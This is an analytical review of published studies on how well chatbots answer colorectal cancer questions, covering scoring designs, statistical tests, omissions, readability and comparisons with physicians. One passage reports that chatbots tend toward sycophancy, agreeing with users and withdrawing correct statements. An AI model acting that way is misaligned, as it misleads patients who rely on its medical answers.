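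The paper describes the replies as highly reproducible because the average scores of the first and second sets did not differ significantly. That test can't show whether the two replies to a given question were alike, since a bad first reply to one question can cancel out a bad second reply to another. The scores for individual questions are better evidence, and they mostly support the claim, as 108 of the 131 questions got the same overall score both times. But a few of the other 23 scores changed a lot. On the surgical question just mentioned, the second reply covered all five points and scored 1. On a question about drug treatment, the score fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

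Peng and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT fell significantly short of the experts, with p below 0.0001 for the overall score. This result was almost inevitable because the book's answers are the marking scheme. The book therefore scores 1 on every question, and ChatGPT can at best match it.

A textbook can score lower than a chatbot when markers grade both. Kinikoglu and Isik (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT-4o Oncology Expert*, took 37 treatment questions on solid tumours from an oncology textbook. They removed the labels from the book's answers and from those of a version of GPT-4o set up for oncology, and scored both out of 8 for accuracy and justification. The chatbot averaged 7.83 and the book 7.0, whereas Peng and colleagues' rule would automatically have ranked the book first. Both markers preferred the chatbot's answer in ten cases, often because the book was out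 of date, and judged the two equally good in 26. The blinding was weak because the markers were the two authors, one of whom had already seen both sets of answers. The model tested also dates from 2024.

### Results by topic

Peng and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the book on each topic. They found no significant difference in radiotherapy, interventional therapy, stoma care, venous care or pain control, and they describe ChatGPT's performance on these topics as exceptionally good. ChatGPT scored significantly lower than the book in basic information, surgery and internal medicine. They suggest this is because these fields are more complex, or because treatment in them changes too quickly for a model trained once.

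The published scores give a different picture. The table averages both replies to each question and ranks the topics by the result.

| Topic | Paper's verdict | Questions | Mean points in the book's answer | Questions below full marks | Overall score | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venous care | strong | 14 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.987 | >0.99 |
| Stoma care | strong | 17 | 3.8 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.25 |
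| Pain control | strong | 21 | 2.8 | 4 | 0.956 | 0.125 |
| Surgery | weak | 16 | 4.7 | 8 | 0.926 | 0.0078 |
| Basic information | weak | 14 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.895 | 0.002 |
| Radiotherapy | strong | 7 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.895 | 0.25 |
| Interventional therapy | strong | 8 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.869 | 0.125 |
| Internal medicine | weak | 34 | 4.3 | 23 | 0.846 | <0.0001 |

ChatGPT did as well on basic information, a "weak" topic, as on radiotherapy, a "strong" one, and it did better on surgery than on either radiotherapy or interventional therapy. For accuracy alone, interventional therapy had the lowest score of all eight topics, 0.89, while surgery reached 0.99. (The paper's results text gives 21 questions for stoma care and 17 for pain control. Its methods and its tables have these the other way round, as here.)

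The verdicts went wrong because they rest on statistical significance, which in this design depends only on whether the score differences favor the book or ChatGPT overall. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores, here the book's and ChatGPT's on each question. In its original form, as GraphPad's *How the Wilcoxon matched pairs test works* explains, the test ignores tied pairs. It ranks the remaining differences by size, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences.

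Here every difference that remains is in the book's favour. In that situation the sizes no longer matter, and the p value can be worked out by hand. GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* compares it to tossing coins: if the two sides were equally good, each question that isn't a tie would be as likely to favour one as the other, so p is the chance that k fair coins all land the same way up. With k questions on which ChatGPT fell below full marks,

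p = 2 × (1/2)^k = 2/2^k.

The p value is 0.25 with three such questions, 0.125 with four, 0.06 with five and 0.03 with six, so it falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only with six or more. The formula reproduces the published p value for all eight topics.

The p value therefore doesn't reflect how bad the imperfect answers were or how many answers were perfect. If ChatGPT had answered only five questions, all completely wrong, the test would have found no significant difference from the book. But it would have found ChatGPT significantly inferior if six answers out of 1,000 had each left out one small point and the rest had been perfect.

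The radiotherapy topic had only seven questions, so ChatGPT had to fall short on at least six for the topic to count as weak. At the rate for the whole study, 56 questions in 131, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Even if ChatGPT had fallen short on radiotherapy as often as it did on basic information, 10 times in 14, the topic would not have counted as weak in nearly two-thirds of cases. A nonsignificant result from so few questions is not evidence that ChatGPT performed equally well across topics, and the paper warns that the small numbers may have skewed these results.

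The length of the book's answers matters too, because an answer with more points offers more chances to leave one out, and a single omission adds to k. The answers on basic information contain 6.5 points on average, and those on pain control contain 2.8. Some of the apparent weakness in basic information may therefore reflect the length of the book's answers. Rapid changes in treatment seem unlikely to explain it, since that section isn't about treatment.

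The recomputed averages don't give a firm ranking either. In interventional therapy, a single question with only two points in its answer lowers the topic's average from 0.94 to 0.87, because ChatGPT's first reply to it lost every point for accuracy. Internal medicine, at the bottom, has 34 questions and 23 imperfect answers, so its low position is more secure. Stoma and venous care do stand out at the top. The book's answers on these topics are fairly short, but both of ChatGPT's replies covered all eight points of the longest answer on stoma care.

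### More omissions than errors

ChatGPT left things out much more often than it got them wrong, and this is the best-supported finding. The book's answers contain 534 points, so the two sets of replies could have covered 1,068 in total. They missed 190 of these, or 18%, and contained 27 wrong elements. Omissions outnumbered errors in every topic, although 14 of the 27 errors were in internal medicine.

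Omissions were not necessarily the bigger danger. The scores don't separate serious errors from trivial ones, and a patient can more easily ask a follow-up question about something missing than notice something false. ChatGPT may also have left out many points that it could have supplied, because the prompt contained only the question and didn't indicate how much detail the markers wanted.

A study of another cancer supports that explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. They posed each task as a focused request, a broad open question and a detailed checklist, and scored the replies against 17,688 criteria tailored to the individual patients. All 30 models made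 worse decisions when the request was broad. The checklist improved their decisions, so asking for completeness can reduce omissions, but the models also made more claims that the record didn't support and broke more safety rules.

In the same study, whether omissions or outright errors were more common depended on the task. Omissions were more common when models chose the initial tests (33.4%) or planned follow-up (30.4%). Outright errors were more common in staging (48.2%), where a model must turn a description of the tumour into categories. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score for decisions, with 94.7 out of 100 for diagnosis and 54.2 for staging. Peng and colleagues asked models for explanations, so the low error rate they found can't be assumed to apply to tasks with a single right answer.

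### Newer models

No study appears to have repeated this kind of point-by-point marking on a book of colorectal cancer questions with a newer model. The closest study covers rectal prolapse, a benign condition in which the rectum slips down and may protrude through the anus. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 15 questions from popular Google searches. In July 2026, they asked each question once in the free versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

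The design avoids several of the earlier weaknesses. The team wrote a checklist for each question in advance from clinical guidelines, chiefly a US one from 2017, and gave half a point for partial coverage. Two colorectal specialists marked the replies without knowing which model had written them. Accuracy had its own five-point scale, so it didn't depend on the length of the checklist. To distinguish serious omissions, such as a missing warning sign, from minor ones, the specialists also noted whether a reply lacked anything that could affect timely care, diagnosis or treatment.

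The graders rated 69 of the 75 replies (92%) fully accurate and found no substantial error or harmful advice in the other six. The median reply covered 91.7% of its checklist, so at least half the replies left out some of what their checklists required. Of the 50 replies to questions with a safety-critical point, six omitted that point, and five of those six came from DeepSeek. ChatGPT 5.5 was fully accurate on all 15 questions and omitted no safety-critical point.

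These figures can't measure progress since GPT-3.5, because the disease, the questions and the checklists all differ, and half points raise the score for coverage. They do show the same pattern of more omissions than errors. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* also found that missing crucial information was the most frequent fault in 90 replies, which usually gave the general facts and left out the specific ones. DeepSeek, for example, did not mention that people at high risk should consider an endoscopic examination even if they have no symptoms, so a patient could read an answer with no false statements and still miss the advice that applied to her.

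## Expert and patient ratings of answers to patients' questions

Most researchers who study patients' questions ask clinicians, or occasionally patients, to rate each reply as a whole, rather than splitting reference answers into points. Most of the ratings published in 2025 and 2026 are for an old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

### Questions that patients wrote

Researchers usually write the questions themselves or copy them from hospital websites. For *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, Maida, Mori and colleagues (2025) instead asked ten people aged 50 to 69 who were eligible for Italy's screening programme to write them. Each person wrote one question for each of four situations: hearing about screening, wanting to take part, getting a positive stool test, and preparing for the follow-up colonoscopy.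 One question was what colon cancer screening means.

GPT-4o answered the 40 questions in Italian in August and September 2024. On a five-point scale, five senior specialists rated the accuracy of the replies at 4.1 on average, their completeness at 4.2 and their clarity at 4.3. They must have given some replies 3 or less for accuracy, because those scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, which is impossible if every score is 4 or 5.

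Answers about how to take part in screening scored lowest for accuracy, at 3.7, while answers about screening in general and about a positive test both averaged 4.3. The right answer about taking part probably depends on how the local programme sends out invitations and test kits, and Maida and colleagues call for answers better adapted to the patient's region and country.

The team asked every question twice, about two weeks apart, and used software to compare the wording of the two replies, which was 86.8% similar on average. That figure can't show whether the advice stayed the same, because a harmless paraphrase may alter dozens of words and changing "three years" to "ten years" alters only one.

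### Patients' trust and experts' scores

The ten Italian patients also judged the replies, rating 95% understandable, 97.5% complete and all of them trustworthy. They seem to have had a higher opinion of the replies than the specialists did, but the two groups used different scales. The patients could only answer yes or no, and a specialist who gave a reply 4 out of 5 might also have called it trustworthy.

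*Communicative competence of generative artificial intelligence in responding to patient queries* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots' answers with those in a printed information book by colorectal cancer specialists. In November 2023, the team put ten questions in Korean to three models that are now outdated: GPT-4, Google's Bard and CLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver. They told the chatbots to match the length of the book's answers. Five health professionals and five patients then rated all the answers in random order, without knowing which came from the book and which from the chatbots. Both groups used the same five-point scale for each of four criteria, so an answer could score up to 20 points.

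The professionals rated GPT-4 highest, at 13.5 points, followed by CLOVA X (12.2), the book (11.8) and Bard (11.5). The patients gave every source a higher score than the professionals did, and they rated Bard highest, at 15.5. The models could outscore the book in this study, but not in the test by Peng and colleagues, which used the book as the answer key.

Both groups rated the answers on four criteria. Three were the same, but the fourth was accuracy for the professionals and their own satisfaction for the patients. Bard, which the patients rated highest, had the lowest accuracy score, 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4. With so few raters and questions, this difference between the groups' rankings could be due to chance, and the patients' scores for the four sources did not differ significantly. The result is still a reason not to treat patients' approval as evidence of accuracy.

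Trust is harder to interpret in a longer conversation. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* warns that chatbots tend to agree with what the user already believes, which is called sycophancy, and may even withdraw a correct statement. Raters who see only one question and one reply can't observe this.

### Differences between languages

In *Performance of large language models in addressing patient queries on colorectal cancer*, Maida, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2025) translated 15 screening questions into 23 languages and asked GPT-4o to answer them between April and June 2025. Five gastroenterologists in each of 28 countries rated the replies. Average accuracy was again 4.1 out of 5. The accuracy score was at least 4 in 17 of the 23 languages, and the completeness score was at least 4 in 20. Scores were lower in Chinese, Dutch and Greek.

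A shortage of training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Chinese and Dutch are not rare online. Scores also differed between countries that share a language. Each country had its own five raters, so a lower score could reflect stricter raters or a worse answer. Differences between national guidelines could also lower scores. To isolate the effect of language, researchers could ask bilingual doctors to rate answers to the same question in both languages.

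Evidence from poorer countries is scarce. Of the 16 studies in *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors*, three came from middle-income countries and none from low-income ones.

### Surgeons' ratings

Siu, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a patient education tool in colorectal cancer*, had eight colorectal surgeons rate GPT-4's answers to eight questions drawn from the literature and Google Trends. The median score was 4.00 for accuracy and 4.25 for safety, and the paper describes the information as "safe but nonspecific". The quality of the answers was "fair" on a version of DISCERN, a checklist for written information about treatment choices, but "high" on a single overall quality score.

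*A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* used the same two instruments on answers to 14 screening questions from May 2025. For overall quality, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.39 and GPT-4o averaged 3.96, about the same as the older GPT-4 in the surgeons' test. The two studies used different questions and raters, so the similar scores don't show whether GPT-4o was better than GPT-4.

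*Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries* (Lindsay et al., 2026) reports lower scores. Seven surgeons at one US institution rated the answers GPT-4o gave in March 2025 to 28 questions about colon, liver and pancreatic cancer. The averages were 3.6 for accuracy, 3.5 for quality and 3.6 for how well a patient could act on the answer. The scale's labels may explain part of the gap, because a 3 meant "good" in this study but is neutral on a scale of agreement, which makes 3.6 a more favorable rating here than it would be on that scale.

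After rating the answers, four of the seven surgeons said they would be comfortable encouraging a patient to use a public chatbot for health information. Two were uncomfortable, one of them very uncomfortable.

The basic design dates from 2023, when Emile and colleagues had experts judge GPT-3.5's answers to 38 common questions. In 2024 Atarere and colleagues tested ChatGPT, BingChat and YouChat on 15 questions about screening and five based on personal experience. Tian and colleagues report that ChatGPT and YouChat performed best in that test, but rate the study's risk of bias as high or serious.

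### Are answers about treatment worse?

Ojha and colleagues presented a study at a meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) in January 2025. They took ten common questions about colon cancer from sources such as the Mayo Clinic and the American Cancer Society, and asked oncology experts how strongly they agreed with ChatGPT's answers. The average rating was 4.72 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The ASCO Post's *ChatGPT Has Limitations in Clinical Utility for Colorectal Cancer* reports that answers on symptoms, prevention and screening were highly accurate, while those on diagnosis and treatment differed significantly from expert opinion (p = 0.034).

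The experts only rated ChatGPT's answers, although this wording suggests that they and ChatGPT gave different advice. They agreed less with the answers on diagnosis and treatment than with the others, and the p value is for this difference. They probably still agreed with both groups of answers. If each group had five questions, the answers on diagnosis and treatment must have averaged at least 4.44, because the other five could not have averaged more than 5.

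With only ten questions, one weak answer can create such a contrast. The ten average ratings add up to 47.2 out of a possible 50, and a single answer with an average of 3 would account for 2 of the missing 2.8 points. The study would need many more questions on each topic to avoid this problem. More experts would not help, since they would be rating the same ten answers.

According to HMP Global Learning Network's *ChatGPT Responses for Colon Cancer Information Were Relevant, Accurate*, Ojha and colleagues agree with Peng and colleagues' explanation that treatment changes too quickly for the model, and add that treatment increasingly depends on the individual patient. Oncologists may also be stricter about treatment because it is their own field, or the treatment questions may have been too broad to answer well in a few paragraphs.

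The surgeons' ratings of GPT-4o in the study by Lindsay and colleagues do not clearly confirm the contrast for colon cancer. Answers on staging and treatment had the lowest average accuracy, 3.29, and answers on problems after surgery had the highest, 3.83, but the staging and treatment group had only three questions, one for each cancer. The colon cancer answer in that group had a median accuracy of 4, the same as the answers on colon cancer symptoms, eligibility for surgery and surgical risks. The liver cancer answer had a median of 3. Among the questions specific to colon cancer, the answer about recovery time was the weakest.

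Drug treatment was also the weakest topic for GPT-3.5 in the 131-question test. Chatbots may well be worse at treatment questions than at others, but the ratings are weak evidence of this for colorectal cancer.

### Omissions and errors that raters accept

Raters without a checklist may overlook what an answer leaves out. In the surgeons' study, GPT-4o's answer on treating pancreatic cancer discussed targeted drugs without mentioning genetic testing, but still received a median accuracy rating of 4. The answer on colon cancer symptoms also received a median of 4, although it wrongly described rectal bleeding as a symptom affecting the whole body.

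Kaumenova and colleagues looked for such faults more systematically. They gave five models a hospital's written instructions for colonoscopy preparation and had each model play both a patient and a coach in 250 conversations. A physician, a medical resident and a medical student checked samples from four of the models against the instructions. The share of correct replies ranged from 68.1% for Mistral Large to 93.5% for OpenAI's o3.

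Omissions were the most common type of error, or tied for it, in all four models. Some replies did not say that the patient needs someone to drive them, and others left out the rule against drinking in the two hours before the examination. Such an omission can lead to the examination being cancelled. The raters found only 17 errors in o3's replies but considered 11 of them harmful, meaning they could plausibly lead to poor preparation, a broken rule on medicines or fasting, or a cancelled procedure.

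The experts accepted some faulty replies even though they had the instructions. One reply classed Tylenol (paracetamol) as an anti-inflammatory drug, and the experts accepted it because they did not consider the mistake dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, which the team used as an automatic marker, flagged this mistake, but it was not a better marker overall because it missed other errors and rejected some correct replies.

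Ratings of single replies also understate the risk in a whole conversation. The sampled conversations with o3 had 4.6 replies on average. If each reply had a 93.5% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that a conversation contained no errors would be about

0.935^4.6 = 0.73.

The observed share of conversations without errors was 76%, so about one in four contained at least one error. GPT-5.1 had similar results, with 93.1% of its replies and 72.8% of its conversations free of errors, though only DeepSeek-R1 marked them. The patients in these conversations were simulated, and real patients may ask vaguer or more emotional questions.

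### Questions without a patient's history

Most of the rated questions are as general as those in the 131-question test. A chatbot can score highly on "What are the different stages and treatments for colon cancer?" by listing the options, but a rater who knows nothing about the patient can't judge whether the list would help that patient.

In the last stage of *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3 and Chinese guideline material interviewed 50 people due for screening. It asked about age, sex, smoking, body mass index, family history, earlier screening and warning symptoms before making a recommendation. Gastroenterologists judged all 50 recommendations consistent with the guidelines and none unsafe.

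In four cases, the questions led the chatbot to a different assessment from a standard risk score, which doesn't cover all of these details. The chatbot recommended a diagnostic colonoscopy for two people with warning symptoms and one who had never followed up a positive stool test. The fourth person had a high risk score but had had a normal colonoscopy a year earlier. A physician was present throughout, which may have affected how people used the chatbot. The chatbot gave no unsafe advice in the 50 cases, but the true rate of unsafe advice could still be as high as about 6%.

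### Reading level

An accurate answer is of little use to a patient who can't follow it. Researchers usually estimate difficulty with a formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which gives the number of years of US schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

The formula measures only the length of sentences and words. A long word such as "colonoscopy" therefore raises the grade even when the patient knows it, and a short abbreviation lowers the grade even when it is obscure.

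GPT-4o's answers in the study by Lindsay and colleagues had an average reading grade level of 14.5, which corresponds to some college education. The paper cites advice to write for patients at a fifth-grade level. Siu and colleagues also found GPT-4's answers hard to read. *The Application of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* describes an early test in which ChatGPT's answers about colonoscopy were harder to read than those on hospital websites.

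Asking for a simpler answer can lower its reading grade level. When Lindsay and colleagues repeated four questions with the instruction "Answer at a 5th-grade level", the median grade fell from 15.6 to 7.1. Wording the questions more plainly lowered it only to 14.5, so patients who write simply may still have to ask for a simple answer.

Simplifying an answer can also change its content. Two of the researchers rated the simplified answers 3.9 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. The surgeons had rated the accuracy of only the original answers, which many patients would struggle to read.

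### What people do after using a chatbot

Few studies have examined whether a chatbot's answers affect what people do about screening. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, measured what people intended to do. In May and June 2025, they randomly assigned 915 US adults aged 45 to 75, who reported no previous screening, to four groups:

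- One group read an expert-written information page for patients from a medical journal.
- Another read a persuasive message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to their age, gender, education, health and other details.
- The third chatted with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words.
- The control group read a short story about a cat and a dog.

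Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within 12 months, both before and afterwards. Compared with the control group, intention to have a stool test rose by 7.5 points with the expert page, 12.9 with the tailored message and 13.8 with the chatbot. All three also raised intention to have a colonoscopy, but neither AI version did better than the expert page. The researchers suggest that many people know little about stool tests, so there is more to tell them, while beliefs about colonoscopy are harder to change.

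People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, with no clear gain. The trial was too small to show that the two worked equally well. Two clinicians each checked 50 of the AI's texts and found no errors, so accuracy does not seem to have been a problem. The tailored messages were slightly easier to read than the expert page (grade 9.4 versus 10.8).

The comparison with the expert page favours the AI, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to persuade and the page was written to inform. A persuasive message by a human writer would have been a fairer comparison. Participants also answered immediately after reading, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. None of the 13 reasons for hesitating in the survey became measurably less important to them.

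Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which 79.9% of 922 people who intended to have a flexible sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower colon, later attended. But personalised information does not always change behaviour. The American College of Physicians' report *CRC screening completion not improved by personalizing risk info* (2025) describes a trial at 41 US primary care clinics that did not involve chatbots. Patients received decision aids and clinicians received notifications, with or without a message about the patient's own risk. The personal messages had no apparent effect on how many patients completed screening within six months.

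A trial on HPV vaccination is more encouraging. Sehgal and colleagues had parents use a chatbot about the vaccine for two weeks. They report that three times as many of these parents' children were vaccinated or had an appointment as in a group without the chatbot.

Studies of patients using a chatbot during treatment can also reveal errors that prepared questions would miss. *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* reports that PENNY-GI, a chatbot that supports patients during chemotherapy, interpreted 98.0% of patients' messages correctly but gave incorrect advice in 7.3% of exchanges about medication and 2.5% of those about symptoms.

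## Closed-ended tests and the comparison with physicians

A closed-ended question offers a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, or four lettered options. Researchers don't have to judge the quality of an explanation, and doctors can take the same test as the models. But someone who knows nothing will still get some answers right by guessing, so readers have to compare any score with the one guessing would produce.

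### Yes-or-no questions for chatbots and doctors

For *The performance of large language model-powered chatbots compared to oncology physicians*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024) wrote 150 questions from the NCCN guidelines for colon and rectal cancer, in forms such as "Is it appropriate to…" and "Can… be given to…". Between August 2023 and January 2024, they asked eight chatbots, all now out of date, each question three times. One of the chatbots, Doctor GPT, was a version of ChatGPT designed to help users identify an illness from their symptoms.

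Nine oncology physicians from three Chinese hospitals answered the same questions, which they received in both English and Chinese. Three were residents (doctors in specialist training), three were fellows (the next grade up), and three were attendings (fully qualified specialists). An answer scored one point if it agreed with the guidelines and none if it didn't.

In the table, accuracy is the average share of the 150 questions answered correctly. The other columns refer to a chatbot's three attempts at each question or to the three doctors at each grade. The "at least two" column is calculated from the published figures.

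| Answered by | Accuracy | All three right | At least two right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 82.7% | 115 | 124 | 17 |
| Doctor GPT | 80.5% | 114 | 122 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.4% | 104 | 121 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 78.0% | 109 | 116 | 24 |
| Attendings | 73.6% | 79 | 117 | 15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73.3% | 94 | 112 | 26 |
| Fellows | 72.9% | 76 | 113 | 11 |
| Bard | 70.0% | 85 | 108 | 28 |
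| Residents | 65.8% | 59 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.9% | 81 | 97 | 36 |
| Llama-2-70B | 61.8% | 77 | 90 | 39 |

Guessing at random would give 50%. Claude 2.1's score is what a model would get if it knew 65% of the answers and guessed the rest. On the same assumption, the attendings would have known 47% and the residents 32%. The article doesn't report how many of the correct answers were yes. If most were, a chatbot that tends to answer yes would have had an advantage.

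### How far the chatbots were ahead

Zhou and colleagues conclude that chatbots can give more accurate medical information than oncology physicians. Four of the eight chatbots averaged higher than the attending physicians, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored below the residents. Only Claude 2.1's lead over the attending physicians was statistically significant, and only in one of the paper's two analyses.

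One analysis compared the average of a chatbot's three runs with the average of three doctors. Repeated runs of one chatbot tend to give similar totals, which makes a modest gap look reliable even though it might not hold on a different set of 150 questions. The other analysis compared the scores from 0 to 3 on each question, and Claude 2.1 beat the residents and the fellows but not the attendings.

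The paper also reports that most of the chatbots got all three answers right more often than the doctors did. This comparison favours the chatbots, because one program answering the same question three times will usually be right or wrong every time, while three people often disagree. A majority vote is fairer to the doctors. At least two of the three attendings were right on 117 questions, compared with 116 for GPT-4 and 124 for Claude 2.1.

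The doctors were also less likely to be wrong all three times, but this isn't strong evidence of knowledge. Three people answering by coin toss would all be wrong on only one question in eight, or about 19 of the 150.

Claude 2.1 gave a plain yes or no in more than 95% of its replies, but every other chatbot did so in fewer than half. The researchers therefore had to judge whether many less direct replies agreed with the guidelines, and the paper doesn't mention blinding. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Doctor GPT, Mixtral and Bard were each right more than 90% of the time when they gave a plain answer. Claude 2.1's plain answers were no more likely to be right than its answers overall.

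The doctors were also at a disadvantage because the answer key was American. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors in different regions follow different guidelines, so an attending in China could have lost marks for answers that were correct under local guidelines. The paper doesn't report how long the doctors had or whether they could look anything up. Three people are also too few to represent a grade of doctor.

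### Results by topic

The next table gives the share of questions in each topic for which all three answers were right. This measure is better for comparing topics than for comparing chatbots with doctors, because it favours the chatbots.

| Topic | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Residents | Fellows | Attendings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 19 | 47% | 79% | 84% | 37% | 47% | 47% |
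| Pathology and molecular tests | 26 | 77% | 77% | 77% | 42% | 62% | 54% |
| Surgery | 28 | 57% | 71% | 82% | 46% | 39% | 64% |
| Non-metastatic colon cancer | 13 | 77% | 77% | 92% | 54% | 69% | 31% |
| Non-metastatic rectal cancer | 22 | 27% | 86% | 91% | 36% | 50% | 59% |
| Metastatic disease | 42 | 48% | 60% | 57% | 31% | 48% | 50% |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did worst on questions about metastatic disease. Doctor GPT answered 24 questions wrong all three times it was asked, so repeating those questions would not have revealed the errors. Of these 24 questions, 14 were about metastatic disease.

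GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on questions about non-metastatic rectal cancer. On individual topics, the only significant difference between a chatbot and a group of doctors was in pathology, where Mixtral outscored the residents.

These scores might have been higher if the questions had come from patients. Zhou and colleagues cite two tests of ChatGPT on prostate cancer. Lombardo and colleagues wrote 195 questions from European guideline recommendations, and only 26% of the answers were completely correct. Caglar and colleagues drew mainly on frequently asked questions from websites and social media, and 94.2% of the answers were completely correct. When they based questions on the guideline's strong recommendations, 76.2% were. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the public questions may already have been in ChatGPT's training text.

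### Newer models in the same journal

In a follow-up study, *Comparative analysis of artificial intelligence tools for the dissemination of colorectal cancer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek explain screening guidelines to the public instead of taking the yes-or-no test. They judged the explanations against the 2024 guidelines of the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology.

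GPT-4o gave an outdated starting age for screening and oversimplified the advice for people at high risk. DeepSeek adapted its text best to the region but needed more accurate thresholds. Claude 3.5 gave a comprehensive framework but left out details that people would need to act on it. Because this task differs so much from Zhou and colleagues', the results don't show whether newer models have moved further ahead of doctors.

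### A multiple-choice test with scores below 28%

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published a far worse result in *Updates in Surgery*. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (2026), they tested six models, all dating from the second half of 2025, on 137 multiple-choice questions in 12 topics. They had adapted the questions from the 2023 edition of China's national guidelines, apparently *The Standard for Diagnosis and Treatment of Chinese Colorectal Cancer* (2023). The zero-shot prompt told the models to give only the letter of the correct option.

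| Model | Published accuracy | Correct answers out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.7% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 16.1% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.3% | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.6% | 20 |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.9% | 19 |

The scores also varied by topic. On endoscopy and imaging, Kimi K2 Thinking answered 10 of 27 questions correctly (37.0%) and Qwen3-Max answered 2 (7.4%). On the overview and screening questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50%, while most other models scored below 30%. No model scored above 20% on local recurrence and special groups of patients. Topics had an average of 11 questions, so a single answer typically changes a score by about nine percentage points, and most differences between topics mean little.

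Chen and colleagues sorted the errors into three types: 65% were failures to retrieve a fact, 25% were failures of logic or reasoning, and 10% were hallucinations. Two of their examples concern rectal cancer treatment:

- **Radiotherapy dose.** A question asked for the dose in a short course of radiotherapy, and models chose the better-known dose for a long course. TMUH's *直腸癌放射治療共識*, the rectal radiotherapy protocol of Taipei Medical University Hospital, shows how different these are. The short course before surgery is 25 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) in doses of 5 gray. The long course is 45 to 50.4 gray in doses of 1.8 to 2 gray.
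- **Surgical margin.** Another question asked how far below the tumour the surgeon should remove the mesorectum, the fatty sleeve around the rectum. The answer in the key was 5 cm, and models chose 3 cm. Chen and colleagues think that the models confused this margin with the one for the bowel wall. A surgeon who followed the wrong answer could leave cancer behind.

In one reported example of a hallucination, models recommended a blood test for all colorectal cancer patients, although the guideline reserves it for those with suspected spread to the peritoneum or ovaries.

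This classification depends on guesswork because the models gave only letters, and a wrong letter might come from a false memory, bad reasoning or a random guess. "Hallucination" is also an odd name for choosing one of the options given in the question. The lack of explanations also weakens the paper's conclusion, quoted in epocrates' *AI chatbots struggle with colorectal cancer questions* (2026), that the chatbots were "often relying on keyword matching".

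### Did the six models perform equally?

AJMC reports that Chen and colleagues found no significant difference among the six models, which suggested to them a shared ceiling. The published scores don't fit this well. The models gave 156 correct answers in total, an average of 26 correct and 111 wrong. A chi-square test measures how far the individual totals depart from that average:

χ² = Σ(correct − 26)²/26 + Σ(wrong − 111)²/111 = 370/26 + 370/111 = 17.6.

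With six models, there are five degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.004, so differences this large would be rare if the models were equally accurate.

The ordinary chi-square test assumes that each model answered a separate set of questions, but all six models answered the same ones. Cochran's Q test is designed for matched answers. Its exact value depends on which questions each model got right, but the models' total scores are enough to calculate a minimum. Q is smallest when the correct answers are spread as evenly as possible over the questions, which gives a Q of 15.0 and a p of about 0.01. The overall difference between the models is therefore significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, however their correct answers overlap.

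Chen and colleagues may have compared the models in pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, and a common correction for that many tests requires a p value below 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. The largest gap, 38 correct answers against 19, has a p value of about 0.005 on an ordinary test, so it would not be significant after that correction. A strict correction could therefore explain the reported lack of significant differences even if the models did not perform equally.

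### Scores below chance

Code & Cure's *The Cancer Exam That AI Failed*, a podcast episode in which an AI researcher and an emergency physician discuss the study, gives the number of options as four. If each question has one correct answer, someone who guesses every time can expect

137 × 0.25 = 34.25 correct answers,

with a standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that figure, of

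√(137 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 5.07.

Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly above 34, the score expected from guessing, so their results are consistent with guessing. Qwen3-Max gave 19 correct answers, three standard deviations below the expected score. A guesser would score that low about once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were between 2.4 and 2.8 standard deviations below the expected score.

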